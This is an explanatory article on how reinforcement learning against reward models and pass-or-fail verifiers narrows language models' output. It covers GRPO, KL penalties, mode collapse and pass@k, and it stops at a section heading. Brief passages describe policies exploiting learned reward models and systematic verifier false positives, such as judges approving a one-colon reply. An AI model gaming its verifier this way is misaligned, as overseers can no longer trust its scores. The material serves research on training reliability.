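# Training language models toward answers a verifier is confident about, and how it narrows their behaviour

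## Verifiers, their confidence, and the kinds of narrowing

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, then usually continue with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, and whatever scores the answers is called the verifier. An algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

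This training mostly takes two forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences and then scores new answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether an answer is correct. RLVR works best where correctness is easy to check, especially in mathematics and programming. In the best-known demonstration, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a model trained only on rule-based rewards improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition, with one attempt per problem.

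The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so training that makes some answers more likely makes others less likely. Most of the answers that lose probability may be wrong, in which case the loss does no harm. But training can also reduce the probability of good answers, such as a second proof of the same theorem, an unusual program that works, or a correct answer in a form that the checker does not accept. How much probability good answers lose has to be measured, and the result depends heavily on what one means by a narrower model.

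### From scores to a changed model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over whole answers to a prompt. A rollout is a single answer sampled from the policy. Researchers measure how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy, which is the model before this training.

A widely used algorithm for turning scores into updates is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier practice required a further network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with its siblings. For every prompt the policy produces a group of G rollouts (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*), the verifier gives each one a reward r, and the algorithm computes an advantage for rollout i:

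Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes the tokens of a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Clipping limits the effect of any one update, and a KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Developers choose the penalty's strength, β. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001 and also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did very little to limit total drift.

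Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts are correct and the verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only 1 of the 16 is correct, its advantage rises to about 3.87. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success, provided that the policy samples it.

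If all 16 rollouts get the same reward, every reward equals the mean, every numerator is zero, and the group contributes nothing to the update. *F-GRPO* (2026) points out that this happens both when all rollouts are correct and when all are wrong. The policy therefore learns only from prompts on which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) reports a training run in which the policy's answers grew until they hit the length limit and no longer contained a final result. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and stayed near zero. Because nearly every rollout failed, most updates had no difference in reward to help the policy recover.

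The formula also gives all correct rollouts in a group the same advantage, whatever methods they use. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, note that the thousandth copy of a familiar solution is rewarded as much as one the model has never produced before.

### What can act as a verifier

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts the verifiers used in RLVR by what they compare an answer with. Answer checkers extract the final result and test whether it equals a reference, using string rules, numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. Execution-based checkers run a program on unit tests or pass a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean. Model-based verifiers are language models prompted or trained to judge an answer against a reference.

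Outside mathematics and code there is often no reference answer to compare with, so developers use reward models or human raters. *DeepSeek-R1* used only rules for reasoning problems, because its developers had seen policies exploit learned reward models during large-scale training. For general helpfulness it used a reward model trained on 66,000 preference pairs, and for safety another trained on 106,000 answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

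Verifiers also differ in where they place the reward. Most score only the finished answer. A process reward model scores each reasoning step, which gives a denser signal but more places for an error to enter. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, add a family called self-reward, which needs no separate verifier. For example, a policy might earn a reward whenever one of its rollouts agrees with the majority of them. This self-confidence reward has no outside check.

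### What it means for a verifier to be confident

One can describe all this as a push toward answers the verifier is confident about, but "confident" has at least three meanings here, and an answer can meet one without meeting another.

In the plainest sense, a verifier is confident about an answer when it gives that answer a high score. The advantage formula takes only scores as input. These scores need not mean anything in isolation, so a reward model may give 3.1 to one answer and 1.4 to another without either number being a probability.

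A calibrated probability of correctness is a stronger property. *CALIBER* (2026) defines an estimator as calibrated if the answers it gives confidence p are correct with probability p. Out of a thousand answers at 0.9, about 900 should be right. Some verifiers produce a probability directly. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to output the probability that a worked solution is correct, using 100 sampled solutions per problem. Other verifiers produce scores that must be converted to probabilities. *WildReward* (2026) used half of the data to fit a curve that maps the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers to a number between 0 and 1.

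A verifier's probabilities are not automatically calibrated. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) used the fraction of an answer's checkable claims that pass as a trust score, and found it overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.111. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the predictions into bins. A predictor can look perfectly calibrated by assigning every answer a confidence equal to the dataset's average accuracy, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, which measures how often a correct answer outranks an incorrect one. For GRPO, the ranking matters more than the calibration, because adding the same amount to every score in a group, or doubling them all, does not change the advantages.

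The remaining sense of confidence is low uncertainty about the score. If five reward models score two answers, one answer might get 7 from every model while the other gets 10, 10, 10, 3 and 2. Both average 7, but one would want to rely only on the first average. The distinction becomes more important as training proceeds, because the policy starts to write text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Pan and colleagues describe the reward model as having to extrapolate at that point, which cannot be seen from a single score. Agreement among several verifiers is an obvious test, but a weaker one than it looks. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models are equivalent to about two independent votes, because their errors coincide. A yes-or-no checker gives even less indication of uncertainty, since it outputs the same 1 for a pass whether its tests are thorough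 or have many gaps.

These are all properties of the verifier. The policy's own certainty is separate, and the term can refer to several quantities. One is the probability that the policy assigned to the words it wrote, but *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) observes that this reflects how likely the text is rather than how likely it is to be correct. Another is the percentage that the model states when asked how confident it is. A third is agreement among rollouts. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses semantic entropy, which is computed by grouping sampled answers by meaning and taking the entropy over the groups. It is zero when every rollout gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. An ordinary correctness reward does not correct this mismatch between certainty and correctness, because it gives the same reward for a right answer whether the policy was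 nearly certain of it or guessing.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi write the false-positive rate as ρ⁺, the probability of acceptance given that the answer is wrong, and the false-negative rate as ρ⁻, the probability of rejection given that it is correct. If the errors depend on nothing except whether the answer is right, a correct answer earns on average 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one ρ⁺. The difference is

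J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

which is how much of the reward signal survives. In one comparison that they cite, on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker made no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, while a language model acting as verifier made 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. That gives a J of about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the model.

In practice, verifier errors are often systematic, meaning that they depend on a feature of the answer. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" every time the answer key has "1/2", and some judge models approve a response that consists of a single colon. The policy can learn to avoid or produce such features. If a feature causes false positives and the policy can produce it at will, the error is exploitable. Error rates measured on a fixed set of answers are a poor guide to exploitable errors, since a policy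 in training may soon produce the feature in every rollout.

What counts as an error also depends on what the designer wants. Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions by their final answer alone and acknowledged that some reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning. A designer who only needs the number can call those solutions correct, but one who wants valid reasoning has to call them false positives and should not count them as evidence that the model knows several ways to solve a problem.

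### Five ways to become narrower

**Token entropy** is the measure of variety that takes the least compute. It is the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution, −Σ p log p, averaged over all positions in its rollouts. At a single position, the entropy is 0 bits if the next token is certain and 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely. Developers commonly log the average during training, and many papers treat a fall in it as a sign that exploration has stopped.

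**Mode collapse within a prompt.** This is the concentration of probability on one or a few answers when others are about as good. To measure it one has to know when two correct answers are different. d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark, ModeBench, around tasks where a program can decide this, such as colouring the points of a graph so that no two neighbours match. Their verifier reports whether a colouring is valid and also which colouring it is. If the correct answers fall into types with shares q₁, q₂ and so on, the measure is

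pairwise diversity = 1 − Σ qᵢ²

or the chance that two correct rollouts differ. It is 0 if they are always the same and 1 − 1/m if they spread evenly over m types.

Concentrated output is a fault only when the model should be more varied. If 90% of people answer yes to a survey question, a model that imitates them should mostly answer yes too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures diversity against a target distribution, using a ratio that is above 1 under mode collapse and below 1 when the model is too varied. Mathematics problems rarely have such a target, so the model is usually compared with the reference policy instead.

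**Fewer solution strategies.** Two proofs can make the same argument in almost entirely different words. Common measures of variety count overlapping word sequences, or convert each text into a vector (an embedding) and measure the distance between vectors. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested both kinds of measure against 80 pairs of correct solutions that 17 annotators had marked as using the same approach or different ones. Light rewording, such as rearranging y = mx + b, was enough to make solutions with the same approach score as more different than solutions with different approaches.

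Their alternative uses a language model to sort correct solutions by approach. The model's labels matched the human labels on 85% of pairs, about as often as two annotators agreed (80%). Their measure, cov@N, is the expected number of approaches among N correct solutions. Before reinforcement learning, sixteen correct solutions from the small model Qwen2.5-3B used about 2.3 approaches on average. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. When Lee and colleagues examined a training method that rewards varied wording, about four fifths of the resulting gain came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach.

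**Lost coverage.** Coverage is the set of problems, or of distinct correct solutions, that a policy reaches within many attempts. The standard measure for problems is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most later work uses. Draw n rollouts per problem, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and average over problems:

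pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k rollouts picked from the n are all wrong. With 10 rollouts, one of them correct, and k = 5, the formula gives 0.5. The tempting shortcut of raising the observed failure rate to the power k gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41, and Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one rollout each and 70.2% with 100, so a score at one attempt can leave out most of what a policy is able to reach.

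The result depends on the sampling temperature. Raising it flattens the token distribution, which lowers the quality of a typical rollout but makes a set of rollouts more varied. For one model, the best temperature was 0.2 with a single rollout (k = 1) and 0.8 with 100 rollouts (k = 100). Comparing two policies at one fixed temperature can therefore favour either.

Pass@k is also a poor guide to variety among correct answers, because it rises with accuracy alone. The same is true of the number of distinct correct answers in k rollouts, as d'Aliberti and colleagues show algebraically. For example, a policy that is right 10% of the time, with its correct answers spread evenly over four types, has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight rollouts and produces 0.73 distinct correct answers on average. If training makes it right 90% of the time, with nine tenths of its correct answers of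 one type and the rest of another, success becomes almost certain and the average number of distinct correct answers rises to 1.53, but pairwise diversity drops from 0.75 to 0.18. GPT-5.6 Sol showed similarly high accuracy and low variety on 128 graph-colouring problems at ModeBench's third level, where all eight of its answers to every problem were valid and 95.1% of the pairs were identical.

**Sameness across prompts, runs or models.** A model can give one user several different answers and still give every user the same several. To detect this, one pools outputs from different prompts, runs or people and asks how many different things are in the pool. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, supply a number for it, with an idea from ecology. Choose a similarity function that equals 1 for identical items and 0 for wholly unlike ones, fill an n × n matrix K with the similarities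 of all pairs, and take the eigenvalues λ of K/n. They are non-negative and add up to 1, so they have an entropy, and the score is

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is an effective number of distinct items, ranging from 1 when all items are identical to n when no two have anything in common. Ninety copies of one item and ten of a wholly different one score 1.38. Doubling the number of equally common, unrelated types doubles the score, whereas the average distance between pairs rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 as two types become four and then eight. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) applied a variant to 73 websites that people had made with the same AI coding tool and obtained 12.0, with an uncertainty range of 9.1 to 15.0.

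Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing the score with a separate measure of quality. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) illustrates why. It used reinforcement learning to make conversations between models more diverse, and the distance between runs grew because each run settled on its own nonsense words. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that different models collapse onto different answers, so two models together cover more solutions than either does alone.

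### Why falling entropy can be harmless

Average entropy mixes several of these things. Yu and colleagues make the mixture explicit. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts the policy's answer, and h(p) the entropy of that yes-or-no outcome. The entropy of the whole answer then splits exactly:

H(answer) = h(p) + p · H(answer, given acceptance) + (1 − p) · H(answer, given rejection)

Consider a problem with two good methods, A and B, and treat each method and each wrong answer as a single text.

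| Policy | Method A | Method B | Wrong answers | Entropy | Effective number of good methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 25% | eight, at 6.25% each | 3.00 bits | 2 |
| Errors gone | 50% | 50% | none | 1.00 bit | 2 |
| Method B lost | 80% | 0% | four, at 5% each | 1.12 bits | 1 |

The untrained policy's 3 bits of entropy consist of 1 bit for success or failure, half a bit for the choice between good methods and 1.5 bits for the choice among wrong answers. The policy in the second row has lost two thirds of that entropy but nothing of value. The policy in the last row has slightly more entropy than the one in the second, so someone who looked only at entropy would prefer it, but it is worse because it still errs a fifth of the time and has lost one of the good methods.

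Real answers also vary in wording. Yu and colleagues therefore split the accepted part further, into valid and invalid reasoning, then into the choice of strategy and the phrasing of a given strategy. They use "mode collapse" only for a substantial drop in the effective number of valid strategies, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the strategies' shares. Settling on one phrasing for each strategy does not count as mode collapse under this definition.

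Their experiments support the warning about entropy. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six variants of RLVR, and the ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy. With one variant, GTPO, entropy fell close to zero early on, yet accuracy on the 500-problem mathematics set rose from 48.6% before training to 61.0% for the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% for the larger. Rejected answers also had higher token entropy than accepted ones at every endpoint they displayed, so a policy's average entropy will tend to fall simply because fewer of its answers are rejected.

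The fall is not always harmless. In every trained model where Yu and colleagues could count valid strategies, the effective number shrank by between 0.1% and 16.3%, and GTPO lost the most at both sizes. These figures come from one training run per setting and one family of models, with another model judging whether the reasoning was valid. The small differences between variants may be noise, but every change was in the same direction.

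Four worries about this kind of training need separate tests. The first is mode collapse, in which the policy stops giving good answers it used to give. The second is loss of novelty, which concerns answers the policy has hardly ever given. Updates come from the policy's own rollouts, so a solution that never appears in a group isn't reinforced. The third is avoidance of hard answers. A problem on which every rollout fails contributes nothing to the update, and a correct answer that the verifier rejects loses probability like any mistake. The fourth is hidden errors, which are the hardest to test for because a false positive raises the training score exactly as a correct answer does. Hidden errors can also do damage when the policy isn't being updated. Cobbe and colleagues used a verifier to pick the best of many sampled solutions, and accuracy improved up to about 400 candidates per problem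 and then declined. They attributed the decline to the search finding incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

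## Why maximising reward concentrates a model on few answers

A policy can lose good answers in two ways. The training objective may score a narrow policy above a broad one, so that better optimisation loses more good answers. Or the objective may score the broad policy at least as high, but training may still end at a narrow one.

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B. Before training, the reference policy gives A with probability 0.30 and B with probability 0.02, so A is 15 times as common as B. The remaining 0.68 goes to wrong answers.

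### The best policy, without and with a penalty

Without a KL penalty, the objective is the average reward of a rollout. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answers. If the verifier scores answer A at 1.0 and answer B at 0.9, the best policy never gives B, even if B is correct. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and regard it as unavoidable when reward is the only objective.

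When a pass-or-fail verifier gives two answers, A and B, a score of 1 each, a policy that always answers A gets an average reward of 1, and so does one that splits its answers between A and B in any proportion. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that the objective doesn't favour any of these policies, so the learning process determines which one the model ends up with.

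A KL penalty removes the tie. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the sum runs over all answers y. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy π moves probability to answers that the reference policy rarely gave. Training then maximises average reward minus β times this divergence. Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two parts combine into one sum:

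J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The quantity in square brackets is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not add up to one. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a distribution π*, and the objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so there is exactly one best policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

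Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, where the reference policy is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and a smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used the formula to work out how much variety the best policy has. Dividing the probability of one answer by that of another cancels Z and leaves

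log( π*(A) / π*(B) ) = log( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β

At the optimum, the log ratio of two answers' probabilities equals their log ratio under the reference policy plus 1/β times the difference in their rewards. The table applies this to the example, where wrong answers always get a reward of 0.

| β | B's probability, both scored 1 | A : B | B's probability, B scored 0.9 | A : B |
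|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 15 | 3.2% | 17 |
| 0.1 | 6.2% | 15 | 2.4% | 41 |
| 0.01 | 6.25% | 15 | 0.0003% | 330,000 |

### Equal scores preserve the ratio, and unequal scores do not

When the verifier scores A and B equally, the reward gap is zero and A stays 15 times as likely as B whatever β is. As β approaches zero, the probability of a wrong answer also approaches zero, while the correct answers keep their relative probabilities. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this limit the filtered model because it is equivalent to sampling from the reference policy and discarding every wrong answer. B's chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples is 28% under the reference policy and 64% under the filtered model.

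If B's reward is 0.1 lower than the common correct answer's, the ratio of the common answer's probability to B's grows by a factor that depends on β. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 2.7, and B still ends slightly above its original 2%. At β = 0.01 it is about 22,000, and B's probability falls to roughly three in a million. At β = 0.001, the value used in *DeepSeek-R1*, it exceeds 10⁴³. At the optimum, a pass-or-fail check therefore does not favour the common correct answer, but a graded confidence score can nearly eliminate a correct answer that scores slightly lower.

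Training can also favour the less common answer. A and B become equally likely when B's score exceeds A's by β times log 15, or about 2.7β. If the verifier scores B 0.1 higher, B overtakes A once β drops below about 0.037, and at β = 0.01 it is nearly 1,500 times as common. A graded score thus concentrates the policy on whatever the verifier is most confident about. Some rewards favour the common answer by design, such as a reward for agreeing with the majority of rollouts. A reward model that has learned a slight majority preference can also lead the policy to follow that preference almost always.

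A higher score often means a better answer, but training amplifies score gaps whether or not they reflect a difference in quality. If rewording a correct answer changes its score by 0.05, which would hardly be surprising for a learned reward model, then β = 0.01 multiplies the probability of the higher-scoring wording relative to the other by about 150.

GRPO can make small gaps in reward matter even more. The formula for the optimum assumes a fixed reward, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose that all 16 rollouts are correct, with 15 scoring 1.0 and one scoring 0.9. The lower-scoring rollout gets an advantage of about −3.87, the same as if it were wrong and the verifier scored it 0. As a policy stops making mistakes, small differences in score between its correct answers come to determine the whole update.

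### Is collapse built into the objective?

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that common settings, including equal rewards, make the objective non-diverse by construction. This follows from the algebra when rewards are unequal and β is small. When rewards are equal, it depends on what the trained policy is compared with. They call a policy multimodal if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and a policy that gives A 94% and B 6% fails that test. But A already made up 94% of the correct answers before training, and the pairwise diversity of correct answers is 0.12 both in the reference policy and at the optimum. The policy therefore inherited its concentration from the reference policy and did not narrow during training.

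The version published at ICLR 2026, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, is slightly more careful than the preprint. Its title limits the claim to generative modelling. The preprint said that coverage depends primarily on β and on the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities, "rather than the type of KL", whereas the ICLR abstract lists the type of regulariser among four factors that jointly determine the target. Both versions say only that common settings "tend to" produce a concentrated target. But the ICLR abstract also concludes that the objective "by construction induces diversity collapse". This is too strong when rewards are equal, if collapse means losing diversity that the reference policy had.

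An answer can have a nonzero probability and still be unlikely to turn up in practice, as with B at three in a million. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) therefore overstates the penalty's protection. It proves that the penalised optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability, provided the reference policy does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. Korbak and colleagues also credit the penalty with avoiding collapse. They use the same formula as GX-Chen and colleagues, so the disagreement is about how large the reward gaps are compared with β and how rare an answer must be before it counts as lost.

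### Why pass-or-fail rewards narrow a policy anyway

Policies trained with a pass-or-fail check mostly lose their variety, even though the optimum preserves the probability ratio between answers with equal rewards. The loss comes from how the policies learn.

If a model gives one correct answer, A, 30% of the time and another, B, 2% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts contains 4.8 copies of A and 0.32 copies of B on average. About 72% of groups contain no B at all. Every correct rollout in a group has the same advantage, so A receives 15 times as much reinforcement as B. A policy computes probabilities by exponentiating numbers called logits and rescaling the results to add up to one. Training adds an amount to each answer's logit proportional to how often that answer turns up, so A's probability grows by a larger factor than B's, which makes A turn up even more often. The ratio would stay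 at 15:1 only if training added the same amount to both logits, and so multiplied both probabilities by the same factor.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put this in an equation. They give each outcome its own logit and let the policy follow the exact gradient of expected reward, with no sampling noise. If a is an outcome's reward minus the policy's average reward, then

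d/dt log( p_A / p_B ) = p_A a_A − p_B a_B

At the start of the example, the average reward is 0.32, so a is 0.68 for both correct answers. The ratio therefore grows at a rate of 0.68 × (0.30 − 0.02), or about 0.19 per unit of training time, even though the verifier gives A and B the same score.

If we treat all the wrong answers as a single alternative and follow the equation to the end, B's probability first rises slightly, peaking at 2.2%, because the wrong answers lose probability to everything else. It then falls as A's probability keeps growing. When the policy answers correctly 95% of the time, A is about 90 times as common as B. At 99%, the ratio is about 200, and B has fallen to 0.5%. Sixteen draws from the 99% policy would include B about 7% of the time, compared with 64% for the filtered model, which is equally accurate.

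Sinha and colleagues overstate their theorem when they call collapse inevitable and the growth of the ratio exponential. With a pass-or-fail reward, the advantage of a correct answer shrinks toward zero as the policy stops making mistakes, and the drift slows with it. In the example, the ratio reaches only about 640 when accuracy reaches 99.9%. They also say the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation as long as the objective remains expected return, but a KL penalty changes the objective and pulls the ratio back toward 15. Their abstract, however, understates the theorem. It ties the growth of the ratio to the difference in reward, but under the equation the more common of two correct answers gains even when their rewards are equal.

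The equation also assumes that each answer has its own logit. In a real network, answers share parameters, so an update that reinforces A may raise or lower B as a side effect.

Small experiments behave as the theory predicts. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training, but by the end nearly every rollout went to the one with 35 paths, despite an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. They attribute this to the larger number of paths, since each one adds to the pull toward its destination. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurs kept the policy reaching both destinations.

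Lochab and colleagues trained a policy without a KL penalty on a short list of possible outputs, three of them correct. Probability concentrated on the correct output that was most likely at the start. When the correct outputs started with equal probability, the policy still collapsed onto one of them, and which one was arbitrary.

### Few rollouts add random drift

That second result needs a different explanation. If two correct answers have the same probability and reward, the right-hand side of the equation is zero and the ratio should not change.

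The balance between equally good methods shifts because a group of rollouts is a small sample. Suppose a policy has two equally likely correct methods, and 15 of 16 rollouts are correct. Because 15 is odd, one method must appear in more of the correct rollouts than the other. That method gets more reinforcement and becomes slightly more probable, so it is likely to be sampled and reinforced more often in later steps.

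Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, isolated this effect with a toy policy that chooses among 300 responses. Forty of the responses are correct, split evenly between two modes (families of answers that represent different lines of reasoning). Both modes start with the same probability and earn the same reward. With groups of 8, 16 or 32 rollouts, the modes' probabilities diverged, generally faster in the smaller groups. In the limit of infinitely many rollouts, they stayed balanced.

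They then tested whether a mode that has become rare can recover. They called a mode under-sampled once a group contained fewer than one example of it on average. They ran 900 trials, varying the group size, the starting imbalance and β (0.01 or 0.05). In 832 of them, a mode became under-sampled within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of these modes recovered within the next 200 updates, and the typical one kept falling toward zero.

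For a group of 16, the threshold is a probability of 1/16, or 6.25%. In the running example, B starts well below it, and even the filtered model would only put B exactly at it. Lochab and colleagues describe answers far below this threshold as unable to recover. Such an answer can still be sampled and reinforced, but this rarely happens, and its probability falls whenever a group without it reinforces other answers.

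The 2.6% is not an estimate for real training, because the trials ran for only 200 updates and used 300 unrelated responses as a crude substitute for a language model. More importantly, training moved away from the starting ratio even though the trials included a KL penalty whose optimum would have preserved it.

### Whether real training reaches the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues tested whether the outcome of training matches the objective's optimum. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and rewarded both numbers equally if the format was correct. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one run with the ordinary objective ended with the model producing a single number, usually 1, which it already favoured before this training.

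Unless the untrained model's ratio of ones to twos was already extreme, sampling feedback explains this result better than the theoretical collapse the paper attributes it to. By the paper's own formula, the best policy would keep that ratio, so runs that started from a less extreme one did not reach the optimum.

Training can easily miss the optimum because missing it loses so little reward. In the example, the filtered model, which keeps B, has a divergence of 1.14 from the reference policy, and a policy that always answers A has a divergence of 1.20. At β = 0.001, this difference gives the filtered model an advantage of about 0.00006 in reward. A gain in accuracy of less than one hundredth of a percentage point would outweigh that advantage, and noise in the rewards or the updates could easily exceed it.

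Dymetman also points out that the formula assumes the policy can represent any distribution, while a real model may be unable to represent the filtered one. A model can easily memorise a single correct answer token by token, but to spread probability over all correct answers in the right proportions, it must coordinate its choices at every point where answers branch.

Dymetman's illustration uses sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and counts a sequence as valid if its first and last tokens match. Of the 27 possible sequences, 9 are valid. The policy conditions only on the previous token, so it picks the last token without access to the first. It can still produce valid sequences by repeating one token throughout. At β = 0.2 the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that do this, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one of them.

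Even a policy that could see both earlier tokens, and so could represent the filtered model exactly, collapsed at small β when training started from the reference policy. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests that the order of training matters as well as the objective. Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction without a guarantee. Language models are also far more flexible than this toy model, and it is unknown how far the argument applies to them.

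### How large β is in practice

This concentration would matter less if developers used a strong KL penalty. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes KL regularisation as ubiquitous, but its strength varies by a factor of 40 between *DeepSeekMath* and *DeepSeek-R1* alone. Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the penalty altogether as needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. With β at zero, the objective no longer favours any particular ratio between correct answers, so the learning process alone determines which of them survive.

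For a pass-or-fail reward, a very small β gains almost nothing at the optimum. Dymetman derives the β at which the best policy reaches a chosen accuracy. To reach 90% accuracy, a β of about 0.23 is enough if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 is enough if it is right half the time. The running example needs about 0.34. A β far below the required value removes very few further errors from the best policy and weakens the constraint on the ratio between correct answers. A low β may still help a policy improve quickly, which is a separate matter from where the optimum lies.

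Replacing the reference policy during training, as *DeepSeek-R1* did, can let the model move further from its original probabilities than β alone would suggest. If B has drifted from 2% to 0.5% before a replacement, the penalty then pulls toward the ratio with B at 0.5% instead of the original ratio. With graded scores, the effects of the score gaps also accumulate across replacements, so ten periods at β = 0.1, each reaching its own optimum, would change the ratio as much as a single period at β = 0.01.

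### Whether forward KL helps

The penalty discussed so far, called reverse KL, averages over the trained policy's own answers. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's answers instead. It becomes very large if the trained policy almost never gives an answer that the reference policy gives often, so it has a reputation for preserving variety.

GX-Chen and colleagues found that this reputation does not carry over cleanly when forward KL is the penalty. The best policy then has a different form,

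π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio, so A stays 15 times as common as B.

When rewards are unequal, the direction of the penalty matters more than the preprint's summary suggests. If B scores 0.9, forward KL gives a ratio of about 61 at β = 0.1, which is worse than the 41 under reverse KL. At β = 0.01, however, the ratio is about 510 instead of 330,000, and B keeps a probability of 0.19%. That is ten times lower than before training, but a user who sampled many answers could still find B.

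Forward KL can also be the whole objective, with the filtered model as the target. The trained policy is then penalised heavily if it omits any correct answer that the reference policy could give. Reverse KL cannot be used with this target, because it is infinite for any policy that could give a wrong answer, as every ordinary language model could. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the field has neglected such alternatives. Dymetman reports that Li, Zhou and colleagues' forward-KL variants improved accuracy both with one attempt and with many.

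When the policy cannot represent the target, training it to cover the target can leave much of its output invalid. In the three-token experiment, the policy closest to the filtered model in forward KL spread its probability over the valid sequences as intended, but only 39% of its output was valid, barely more than the 35% without training.

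## Penalising answers the verifier is unsure about

Training on a graded score can make a model almost stop giving a correct answer that scores slightly lower than another. Some developers create such score gaps deliberately, by lowering an answer's reward when the verifier is uncertain about its score. This method, which researchers call pessimism, is the most literal way to train a model toward answers the verifier is confident about. It applies mainly to learned reward models, since pass-or-fail checkers give no measure of uncertainty.

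### Why developers penalise uncertainty

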